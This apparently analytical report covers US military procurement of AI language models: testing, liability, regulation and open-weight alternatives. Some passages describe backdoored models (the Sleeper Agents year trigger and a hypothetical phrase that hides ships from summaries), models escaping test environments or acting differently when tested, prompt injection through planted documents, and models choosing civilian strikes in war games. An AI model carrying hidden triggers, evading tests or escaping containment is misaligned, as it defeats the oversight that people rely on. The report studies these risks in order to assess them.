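Some weapons, including supervised defenses such as the drone gun, are exempt from the senior reviews but still need testing. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", and explicitly says that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk.

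Most of what the labs sell to the Pentagon seems to fall outside the directive. It covers only weapon systems, so it probably didn't apply to Claude when Claude answered questions inside Maven. It also excludes cyber capabilities, although hacking is one of the abilities that worry the labs most. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should also count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data and selects targets. That would close much of the gap, because a bad target list can kill people even if a human fires the missile.

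On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was September 3, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

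Horowitz is fairly relaxed about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Soldiers do have good reason to reject a weapon that might shoot at them, but they have less reason to notice a fault that mostly endangers civilians far away.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons are. After the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon repeatedly refused to say which weapons had been reviewed, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports.

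### How the Pentagon tests language models

After the Pentagon announced its awards to all four labs in July 2025, a reporter asked its AI office whether it had checked the models first. An official replied that the office would assess "opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was using "risk management practices", then declined to say more. DefenseScoop reported the exchange in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

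Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thought this was a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the organizations that became the AI office. In that job he kept sensitive details from reporters but talked about testing because, he said, "I owe it to people to talk about this". Shanahan wants the Pentagon to study the labs' test results and run its own tests. The Pentagon could say which tasks it had tested models on, who judged the answers and whether any failures had kept a model out of use, without publishing a model's weaknesses.

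Shanahan also wanted to know whether the labs had given the government their model weights, because testers with the weights could do much more than type in questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share its weights. Loading a copy of Claude onto a server approved for classified work doesn't by itself give government testers the right to examine the weights.

The Pentagon has shown that it can test language models well. In January 2025 it described an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three models to summarize medical notes and answer medical questions, and recorded over 800 possible faults. The exercise had defined tasks, realistic users and a written record of failures, which is much of what assurance requires. Nothing comparable seems to be public for the models on classified networks.

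A few months later, the Pentagon reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress had created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get assessments of new weapons that were independent of the offices buying them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said the office was doing redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

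Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that she sees the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office as a signal that the Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster, without the checks it has relied on since the 1980s. The cut didn't end operational testing, because the Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests. But under Directive 3000.09 the office sets testing standards and approves the plans for major weapons, and it now has half the staff to do this as more weapons include AI. There is no public evidence that the cut has let a faulty language model through testing.

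Khlaaf also mentioned Grok, which had praised Hitler that month after xAI changed the model's standing instructions. The example shows why one round of testing isn't enough, since a company can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. A weapon covered by the directive would need new tests after a change like that, but it isn't clear that a chatbot on a military network would need them.

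Officials have since promised more testing but described little of it. In June, Trump ordered agencies to test AI for security and reliability, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Congress had already told the Pentagon in the fiscal 2026 defense act to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Yet in July, Warren complained that the department had given no meaningful details of its testing and had cited only the numbers of users, prompts and agents as proof of success. These numbers measure how much people use a model, not how often it is wrong.

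### What the labs' own frameworks look for

The labs' safety frameworks focus on different dangers. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. Labs also look for misaligned behavior, such as a model hiding what it is doing.

A lab wants to know the worst that a model could do for anyone who uses it, whereas a military tester wants to know whether a particular unit can rely on it for a particular job. Either could miss a failure that the other would catch:

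| Failure | Would mission testing catch it? | Would a lab's framework catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves warnings out of intelligence summaries | Probably, if the test files are realistic | Probably not, because the harm depends on the job |
| An enemy plants misleading text in a document the model reads | Probably, if testers play the enemy | Sometimes |
| The model helps an amateur make a biological weapon | No, because no military job involves this | Probably, since labs test for it directly |
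| The model breaks out of its test environment | Only by chance | Possibly, since labs look for this kind of behavior |
| The model behaves well only when it detects a test | Probably not | Possibly, though no method is reliable |

The two approaches would work better together. A lab that knew how analysts used its model could write more realistic tests, and the military could learn from the lab what strange behavior to look for. The labs' 2025 agreements provide for some of this exchange, including the labs' forecasts of the dangers of their next models.

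Khlaaf objects to relying on these forecasts for reasons beyond the labs' conflict of interest. The AI Now Institute quotes her as calling it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let companies decide on risks with life-or-death consequences. She also doubts that the companies are fit to make these decisions, given the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and would rather have outsiders assess the risks.

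The labs know things about their next models that nobody else knows, so the Pentagon should ask for their forecasts. Missile makers also predict how reliable their missiles will be, but the Navy still test-fires some to check. A lab's forecast is useful for deciding what to test, and Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the Pentagon accepts the forecast instead of testing. The released contracts don't make clear whether it does.

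### A benchmark of targeting decisions

Researchers outside the government have also built tests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models attack civilians in a simulated air war. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Half of the actions were military strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. Each of the three models played 30 simulations, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

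| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also assigned each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made the models look safer than a long one. The choice of model mattered more than the region, although the difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA and Gemini.

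The models mostly avoided striking civilian targets, compared with what chance would produce. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices, and if they chose at random, about 42 would be strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA made fewer than four. But attacking a hospital on purpose is a war crime, and an officer wouldn't accept an adviser who suggested it once every few exercises. An engineer using the hazard grid would rate Gemini's civilian strikes "occasional" if they divided by the number of choices, and "frequent" if they divided by the number of simulations.

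The experiment is weak evidence about the models the military now uses. The models tested are old, and none was a government version. They also played countries, some with aggressive roles, rather than advising an American officer. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged violence and that the study has no human players for comparison. The experiment is mainly useful as a method, because the Pentagon could run the same kind of test on every model it considers buying.

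Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the crises. The study is about escalation, so it doesn't show whether newer models choose lawful targets more reliably.

### Whether the Pentagon would reward safer models

A military customer has good reasons to demand more than the labs now provide. It could refuse to use a model without independent tests and a record of every serious failure. Some of the benefits would reach civilians, since a lab that stopped its model from omitting warnings from intelligence reports would probably improve the model's medical summaries too. Congress may push in this direction. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, as it stood in the summer, would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons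 and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS. A Senate committee approved the bill's rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

But the Pentagon has mostly asked for speed. Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to test them on realistic work, and none to show that a deadly mistake is a one-in-a-million event. Still, there are good reasons to hurry. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries are building. A test that takes a year would leave soldiers with an old model, which may make more mistakes than the new one.

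The Pentagon also rewards obedience from its suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June order's section on "assurance" calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for contracts that stop vendors from disabling important systems without federal approval. Both are reasonable for an army to want, but the second concerns the supplier's behavior more than the model's. The order also tells officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A lab might conclude that a refusal would hurt it more than an error.

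Test designers could build the same preference into their scores. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted a refusal as a success. A mission test that counted every refusal as a failure would lower a model's score for the same behavior. The wording about "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed OpenAI document could have had this effect unless the test left out unlawful requests. A lab that trained its model to pass such a test could make it more useful for intelligence work but also more willing to help with a crime.

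Even a well-designed mission test would leave out most of what the labs worry about. A model could summarize 10,000 reports perfectly and still deceive its users when it had more freedom to act. This gap matters more as the military gives models longer tasks and access to more of its systems.

Military testing therefore seems to have changed the labs' models very little so far. The Pentagon hasn't published demanding requirements for language models, and it brings labs too little revenue to make them redesign their main products. That fits the commercial-supplier forecast. The White House's pre-release review is probably the government's best chance of changing the models through testing, because a lab that fails it may have to withhold a product from all its customers.

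## Whether defense work protects labs from regulation

When a model causes harm, victims can sue the lab and regulators can investigate it. The big weapons makers have some protection against both. Courts block certain lawsuits over equipment that the government designed, and Congress and the Pentagon have reasons to keep the companies healthy. The prime-contractor forecast implies that labs will gain similar legal and political protection as their military work grows. At the end of 2026, the legal protection covers only a small part of their business, and there is little sign of the political protection.

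### The government contractor defense

In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly because the escape hatch opened outward and could not be opened against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law can block a suit like this, even though Congress had passed no such statute.

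The government's contract had required a hatch that opened outward. If companies had to pay damages for following the government's design, the majority reasoned, they would refuse the work or charge more for it. A maker of military equipment therefore has a defense against a claim about its design if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
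3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The defense protects the government's choices more than it protects the company. In the majority's example, an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have the same hatch. The government has no real interest in the hatch, so a victim could still sue.

### One mistake, three customers

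Suppose a model summarizes medical records and leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor relying on the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient dies. The lab's legal position depends heavily on who bought the model and what they asked for.

| | Custom military version | Standard model, bought by the Army | Standard model, bought by a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer specified | Leave out records more than five years old, so that the summary fits a medic's screen | Price, speed and security | Nothing beyond the lab's normal options |
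| Why the allergy was missing | The record was eight years old | The model made a mistake | The model made a mistake |
| Did the government approve the feature that caused the death? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the lab have to warn the government? | Yes, if it knew the cutoff would hide old allergies and the Army didn't | A warning probably wouldn't help | Not relevant |
| Would the defense work? | Probably | Probably not | No |

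A civilian's family could sue the lab under ordinary state law, and the lab couldn't use its Pentagon contract as a defense, even if its military and civilian customers used identical weights. A soldier's family has more reason to sue the lab than a civilian's, because service members generally can't sue the government for injuries suffered on duty.

The government contractor defense is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can write a precise specification for billions of weights. The Pentagon would more likely specify results, such as a maximum error rate of 1 percent. The lab could then argue that a fatal error was one of the errors the Army had accepted. The victim's family could answer that the Army had approved an error rate, not that particular error. No court appears to have decided the question.

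The warning condition should be easier to meet, because the risk forecasts that the labs give the Pentagon could also serve as legal warnings. A lab that hid a danger might later lose its legal defense, which gives it a reason to be candid. This partly answers Heidy Khlaaf's worry that the labs have a conflict of interest.

Contractors had hoped for much broader protection in war zones. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor for supervising the bomber poorly. An Army investigation had put most of the blame on Fluor. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat, but the Supreme Court revived it 6–3. It held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government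 told it to do the very thing the victim is suing over.

Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that defense contractors will rethink their risks and prices. The ruling also matters for the engineers OpenAI is placing with military commands, since they provide a service, as Fluor did. If one of them ignored an instruction about which records to load and caused a death, OpenAI couldn't have a lawsuit dismissed just because the death happened in a war zone.

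A lab is safer from lawsuits when the victim is really complaining about a military decision, such as an officer's order to strike. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of people on board sued makers of the Navy's Aegis combat system, and a federal appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992. *Hencely* may have weakened some of the reasoning behind that decision. Still, relatives of people killed in an air strike would have great trouble suing a lab whose model an officer had consulted.

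These rules slightly favor a lab that lets the Pentagon choose how its model behaves. If the Pentagon specified "minimal refusal rates" and the model then helped with something it should have refused, the lab could say it had followed the Pentagon's instructions. A lab that decides for itself what its model refuses is responsible if a refusal causes a death.

### Indemnities, secrets and exemptions

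Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work when insurance won't. A senior official must approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk. The Army indemnified the maker of its anthrax vaccine this way in 1998. An indemnity lets victims collect at taxpayers' expense, whereas the *Boyle* defense can leave them with nothing.

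The labs have a reason to want such an indemnity. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. No lab appears to have received an indemnity, and it would normally cover only risks from the military contract, not a disaster involving the public version of Claude.

The state secrets privilege can also end a lawsuit. It lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss the case if a fair trial is impossible without that evidence. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed a suit over sailors who died when Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark*. The plaintiffs said the ship's Phalanx gun, made by General Dynamics, was defective, but a trial would have exposed military secrets. A suit about a model on a classified network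 could easily end the same way. But only the government can claim the privilege, so a lab on bad terms with the Pentagon couldn't count on it.

AI laws have their own exceptions for military work:

- **European Union.** Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. "Exclusively" is the important word. A version of Claude built only for an allied army would be outside the act, but the Claude that European companies use would not.
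- **California.** SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, has no general exemption for defense suppliers. It does exclude lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, let developers redact documents for national security, and give way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely after amendments in 2026. It doesn't appear to have a blanket exemption for defense suppliers either.

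All these protections apply only to a company's military work. They therefore cover much of what Lockheed does but little of Anthropic's legal exposure, nearly all of which comes from its civilian business.

### How the primes gain influence

The primes' political protection starts with jobs. As defense secretary, Dick Cheney tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, but Congress kept funding it. Boeing built part of the Osprey near Philadelphia and Bell built part in Texas, with suppliers in dozens of other states.

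The companies also hire people who know the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 people who had recently been senior or procurement officials there.

Finally, the Pentagon often has no other supplier. In October 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay more than $950 million over charges that included overbilling the Pentagon and bribing a Qatari official, but it remained one of the country's main missile makers. Primes can therefore still be punished for breaking the rules. Their main advantage is that the government can hardly stop buying from them.

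The labs provide far fewer jobs than traditional prime contractors, and their staff work mostly in a few rich cities. Data centers reach many more congressional districts, but they employ few people once they are built, so a member of Congress would probably find a closing aircraft plant much harder to ignore than a closing data center. Data centers can also annoy the neighbors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump supports building them quickly despite local concerns.

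AI labs also spend less on lobbying than the primes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the $7.7 million that nine AI companies spent on defense lobbying modest beside the hundreds of millions it attributes to the five biggest primes. Those five together report only tens of millions of dollars a year in federal lobbying, so the larger figure must include other spending or cover several years. Even so, the gap is wide, though it may be closing, since the nine companies and their employees gave about 60 percent more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

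On senior people, the technology industry has done better by sending its own into government:

| Person | Link to the technology industry | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Feinberg | Co-founded a private equity firm that invests in Pentagon contractors | Deputy defense secretary |
| Michael Kratsios | Former executive at Scale AI, a data company | Trump's science and technology adviser |
| Michael Obadal | Formerly at Anduril | Under secretary of the Army |
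| Bob McGrew and Kevin Weil | Former OpenAI executives | Officers in an Army technology unit |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist | Member of the Defense Policy Board |

OpenAI has also recruited in the traditional direction, from the military to industry, by appointing the retired general Paul Nakasone to its board. But most of the people in the table come from investors, integrators and data companies. They may want the Pentagon to buy AI quickly but care little which lab gets the money or whether regulators burden it.

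### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has shown little deference to the Pentagon's suppliers. In September 2025, two months after the Pentagon's awards, its commissioners voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. The seven included Google, OpenAI and xAI, three of the four labs with awards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The orders are mild evidence of the FTC's willingness to act against suppliers, because they were for a study and didn't accuse anyone.

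A year later the agency took a more serious step, confirming an investigation in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed both labs, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Both received subpoenas despite their different standing with the Pentagon, which had just added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil but had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but the agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

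State officials have even less reason to care what the Pentagon thinks. In December 2025, 42 states warned OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI to protect vulnerable users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Six months later they subpoenaed OpenAI first, in an investigation that Condon (2026) describes in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. OpenAI was by then on the Pentagon's list of classified suppliers, but the states investigated it anyway, probably because so many people use ChatGPT.

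### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". The pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also leaves room for future laws.

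The companies agreed on dates in December. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. However, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

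The accord regulates labs lightly, but it gave Anthropic the same terms as the Pentagon's favored suppliers. Meta also got those terms, although it wasn't among the eight companies that the Pentagon signed up in May. If defense work were the reason for the leniency, Anthropic and Meta should have faced stricter terms.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic thinks it may get worse treatment than its rivals. In the filing it made public on October 26, it warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its positions on AI safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible forms, including investigations, selective enforcement and unfavorable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic added that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. It still expects to keep speaking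 out about AI policy.

The Deccan Chronicle notes that such warnings are routine, especially for government contractors. Anthropic's is more specific than most, with reason, since the June export order applied only to its models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model but did not order it to.

That contrast is the best evidence that good standing with the Pentagon might help a lab with other agencies, but it is weak. Officials gave a safety reason for the order, and OpenAI had just seen the order's effect on Anthropic, so a request may have been enough for OpenAI. Anthropic also lost both its contracts and much of the administration's goodwill because of its quarrel over military use. A lab that had never sold to the Pentagon but had publicly defied the president might have fared just as badly.

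### Telling defense influence from ordinary lobbying

There appears to be no documented case of a regulator exempting a lab from a rule because of its defense work. The AI industry as a whole has had some success in Washington. For example, the June executive order on reviewing models before release was softer than an earlier White House version, after changes by David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump. But the order made the review voluntary for every developer, including Anthropic.

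Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin that leading AI companies portray too much regulation as a danger to national security. A company with no military customers can also tell Congress that strict rules would help China, so the success of this argument is poor evidence that supplying the Pentagon protects labs from regulation.

A Pentagon official asking a regulator to be lenient with a particular supplier would be better evidence. An official could easily make that request through the White House task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. If the FTC dropped its case against OpenAI after Michael objected, while pursuing Anthropic over similar incidents, it would be hard to attribute the difference to ordinary lobbying.

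## Open-weight models as an alternative to the closed labs

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it switched to other closed models, whose developers control the weights. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. A good enough open-weight model would limit what any closed lab could charge the Pentagon or demand from it.

### What the military gains by holding the weights

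Although Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude on classified networks, open weights would give the military more freedom in four ways:

- **No network link.** The military can run the model on a ship or at a remote base, on whatever hardware it has, whereas OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud.
- **Its own tuning.** Cleared staff can train the model on classified reports without bringing in a lab's engineers.
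- **No supplier veto.** If the model refuses a task, the military can try to train the refusal out.
- **No forced updates.** A unit can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes.

An open-weight model's license can restore some of the developer's veto over its use. Meta used to ban military use of its Llama models, even though people could download them. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and its license includes an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon couldn't detect a violation on an isolated network, but the Pentagon's lawyers would still have to decide whether to accept the policy. The startup Reflection released its model, Beam, under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

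### What the military takes on

The first burden is hosting the model. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill more than a terabyte of memory. Amazon has also optimized Ergo for its own chips, so it may be harder to run on other hardware.

Models that fit on smaller hardware are weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by three points on a widely used index. The best model that fits on one server trailed the best closed model by 10 points, and the best that fits on one graphics processor trailed it by 23. A ship with a single graphics processor would therefore lose much more capability from its limited hardware than from using an open model.

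The military would also have to secure and maintain the system. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26 percent named security or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. The Pentagon has more money than most of these developers, but its security approvals are slower.

Tuning creates more testing work because the developer's safety results may not hold for the altered model. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection supplies tools for measuring how tuning changes Beam's abilities and safeguards. The military would still have to test the tuned model on its own tasks.

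The hardest risk to test for is hidden behavior that someone planted during training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. A military model could be trained to leave one type of ship out of its summaries whenever a certain phrase appeared, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably never try it. Running the model on an isolated network would keep it from sending secrets out but wouldn't prevent wrong answers.

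Closed models could also have planted behavior. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that outsiders can't detect some failures in closed models, whereas many researchers can examine open ones. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips that run open models. Access to the weights does give testers more to work with, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to find what triggers planted behavior. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to avoid capable Chinese models, which Axios says it does because of security risks.

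### Which open models the military has used

Meta lifted its ban on military use of Llama in November 2024. Scale AI then offered Defense Llama, a version it had tuned for military work. Later that month, *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) reported that the Air Force and several intelligence groups were testing models from Meta and others. Most of the military's work with generative AI still seemed to be small projects and trials.

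OpenAI released two open-weight models, known as gpt-oss, in August 2025. EdgeRunner AI, a defense startup, tuned the smaller one on military documents and reported that it roughly matched GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, on tests of military knowledge. EdgeRunner wrote the tests and sells the model, so this is modest evidence, but it fits Axios' observation that a weaker open model with good private data can sometimes rival frontier models.

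Nvidia and Reflection were among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Nvidia already had a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. Reflection, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, hadn't released any model. In July Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection anyway and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, but she gave no evidence in her letter that anyone had.

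Reflection unveiled its model Beam on October 5, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), and published the weights on October 16, five and a half months after the Pentagon announced the agreement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models and describes Reflection's government deals as memoranda without a price. If that is right, the Pentagon had committed little money to an untested product. It probably wanted an American supplier of open models before a strong one existed, but that doesn't answer Warren's question about the criteria.

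### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if the Pentagon won't use Chinese models, its gap is about six months instead of three.

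The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to military work, because developers can train for tests they have seen but haven't seen the military's files. Ergo's lag on that work could therefore be well over six months.

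Amazon (2026) published scores that show how much the gap depends on the work:

| Type of work (test) | Ergo | Beam | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 90.8 |
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 70.0 | 48.5 | 3.0 | 76.4 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 42.0 | 3.7 | 75.2 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 21.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
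| Very long programming jobs (Ultra Long Horizon) | 20.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran many of these tests itself, and the last one is its own. The first row may also understate the differences between the models. On a newer version of that test, Mozilla found that Anthropic's Fable 5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Even so, Ergo is generally close to the closed models on short professional tasks and far behind on long independent ones, while the two models from the Pentagon's open-weight suppliers are much further behind.

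### Which military tasks need the frontier

Much of what the military does with AI doesn't need the best model. The judgments below are rough:

| Task | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|
| Translating a message, summarizing a few reports or filling in forms | No |
| Answering questions from repair manuals on a ship without a link | No, and a frontier model probably wouldn't fit on the ship's hardware |
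| Finding several related facts in thousands of pages | Often |
| Carrying out a software or planning job over several days | Yes |
| Finding unknown software flaws before an enemy does | Usually |

According to Mozilla, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on a test of finding several facts in about a million tokens of text (a few thousand pages), while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. An intelligence analyst searching that much text would notice the difference.

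Open models can already do some offensive cyber work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that China's GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. But an enemy can download GLM or Kimi too. A model that defends a network has to keep up with the attackers, unlike a translation model, which will still be good enough next year if it is good enough today. If the Pentagon relied only on American open models for cyber defense, it would be about three months behind a Chinese model that anyone can download for free.

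Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A military customer would probably use both kinds.

### How the gap affects bargaining

A lab's power over the Pentagon depends on how much less capable the next best model is and on the one-time cost of switching to it.

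Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a three-month lead lets a model do tasks about 1.5 times as long, and an eighteen-month lead about 10 times as long. Suppose an open model can finish a job that takes a skilled person eight hours, and moving to it would cost the Pentagon $20 million. The dollar values here are invented:

| | Three-month gap | Eighteen-month gap |
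|---|---|---|
| Longest job the closed model can finish | 12 hours | 77 hours |
| Extra value of the closed model per year | $5 million | $60 million |
| One-time cost of switching | $20 million | $20 million |
| Most the lab could charge above the open model's cost over three years | $35 million | $200 million |

With the three-month gap, switching costs make up more than half of the lab's premium, so the Pentagon could save the most by making its software work with any model. With the eighteen-month gap, they make up only a tenth, so easier switching would barely help.

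The gap also matters if a lab refuses to supply its next model. The old model keeps working on the classified network, and an open model three months behind would match it within about three months. Moving Maven off Claude took months, so by the time the Pentagon had finished a similar move, the open model might be almost as good as the one it replaced. With an eighteen-month gap, the Pentagon would have to keep using the old model for a year and a half or accept a worse one. At six months or more, Ergo falls between these cases.

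For now, the Pentagon's next best alternative to a closed model is usually another closed model, so open models don't affect prices much while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are competing for the work. They would matter more if those companies merged, raised prices together, or all refused the same use. For example, a shared refusal to build fully autonomous weapons would be less effective if the Pentagon could tune Beam for the job than if the job needed a model that only the closed labs had.

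The Pentagon said the May agreements would prevent "vendor lock". Warren cites a report that officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. Anthropic doesn't appear to have accepted the standard, and it earns too little from the government to need the deal.

### A new kind of entrenched contractor

A company that gives away its model weights can still become hard to replace. TBPN Digest (2025) compares Reflection's business to Red Hat's, which gives away software and charges companies for support. Reflection plans to sell testing, customization and tools for building agents. If its engineers tuned Beam for a command, wrote the tests and ran the system for three years, the command could find them very hard to replace.

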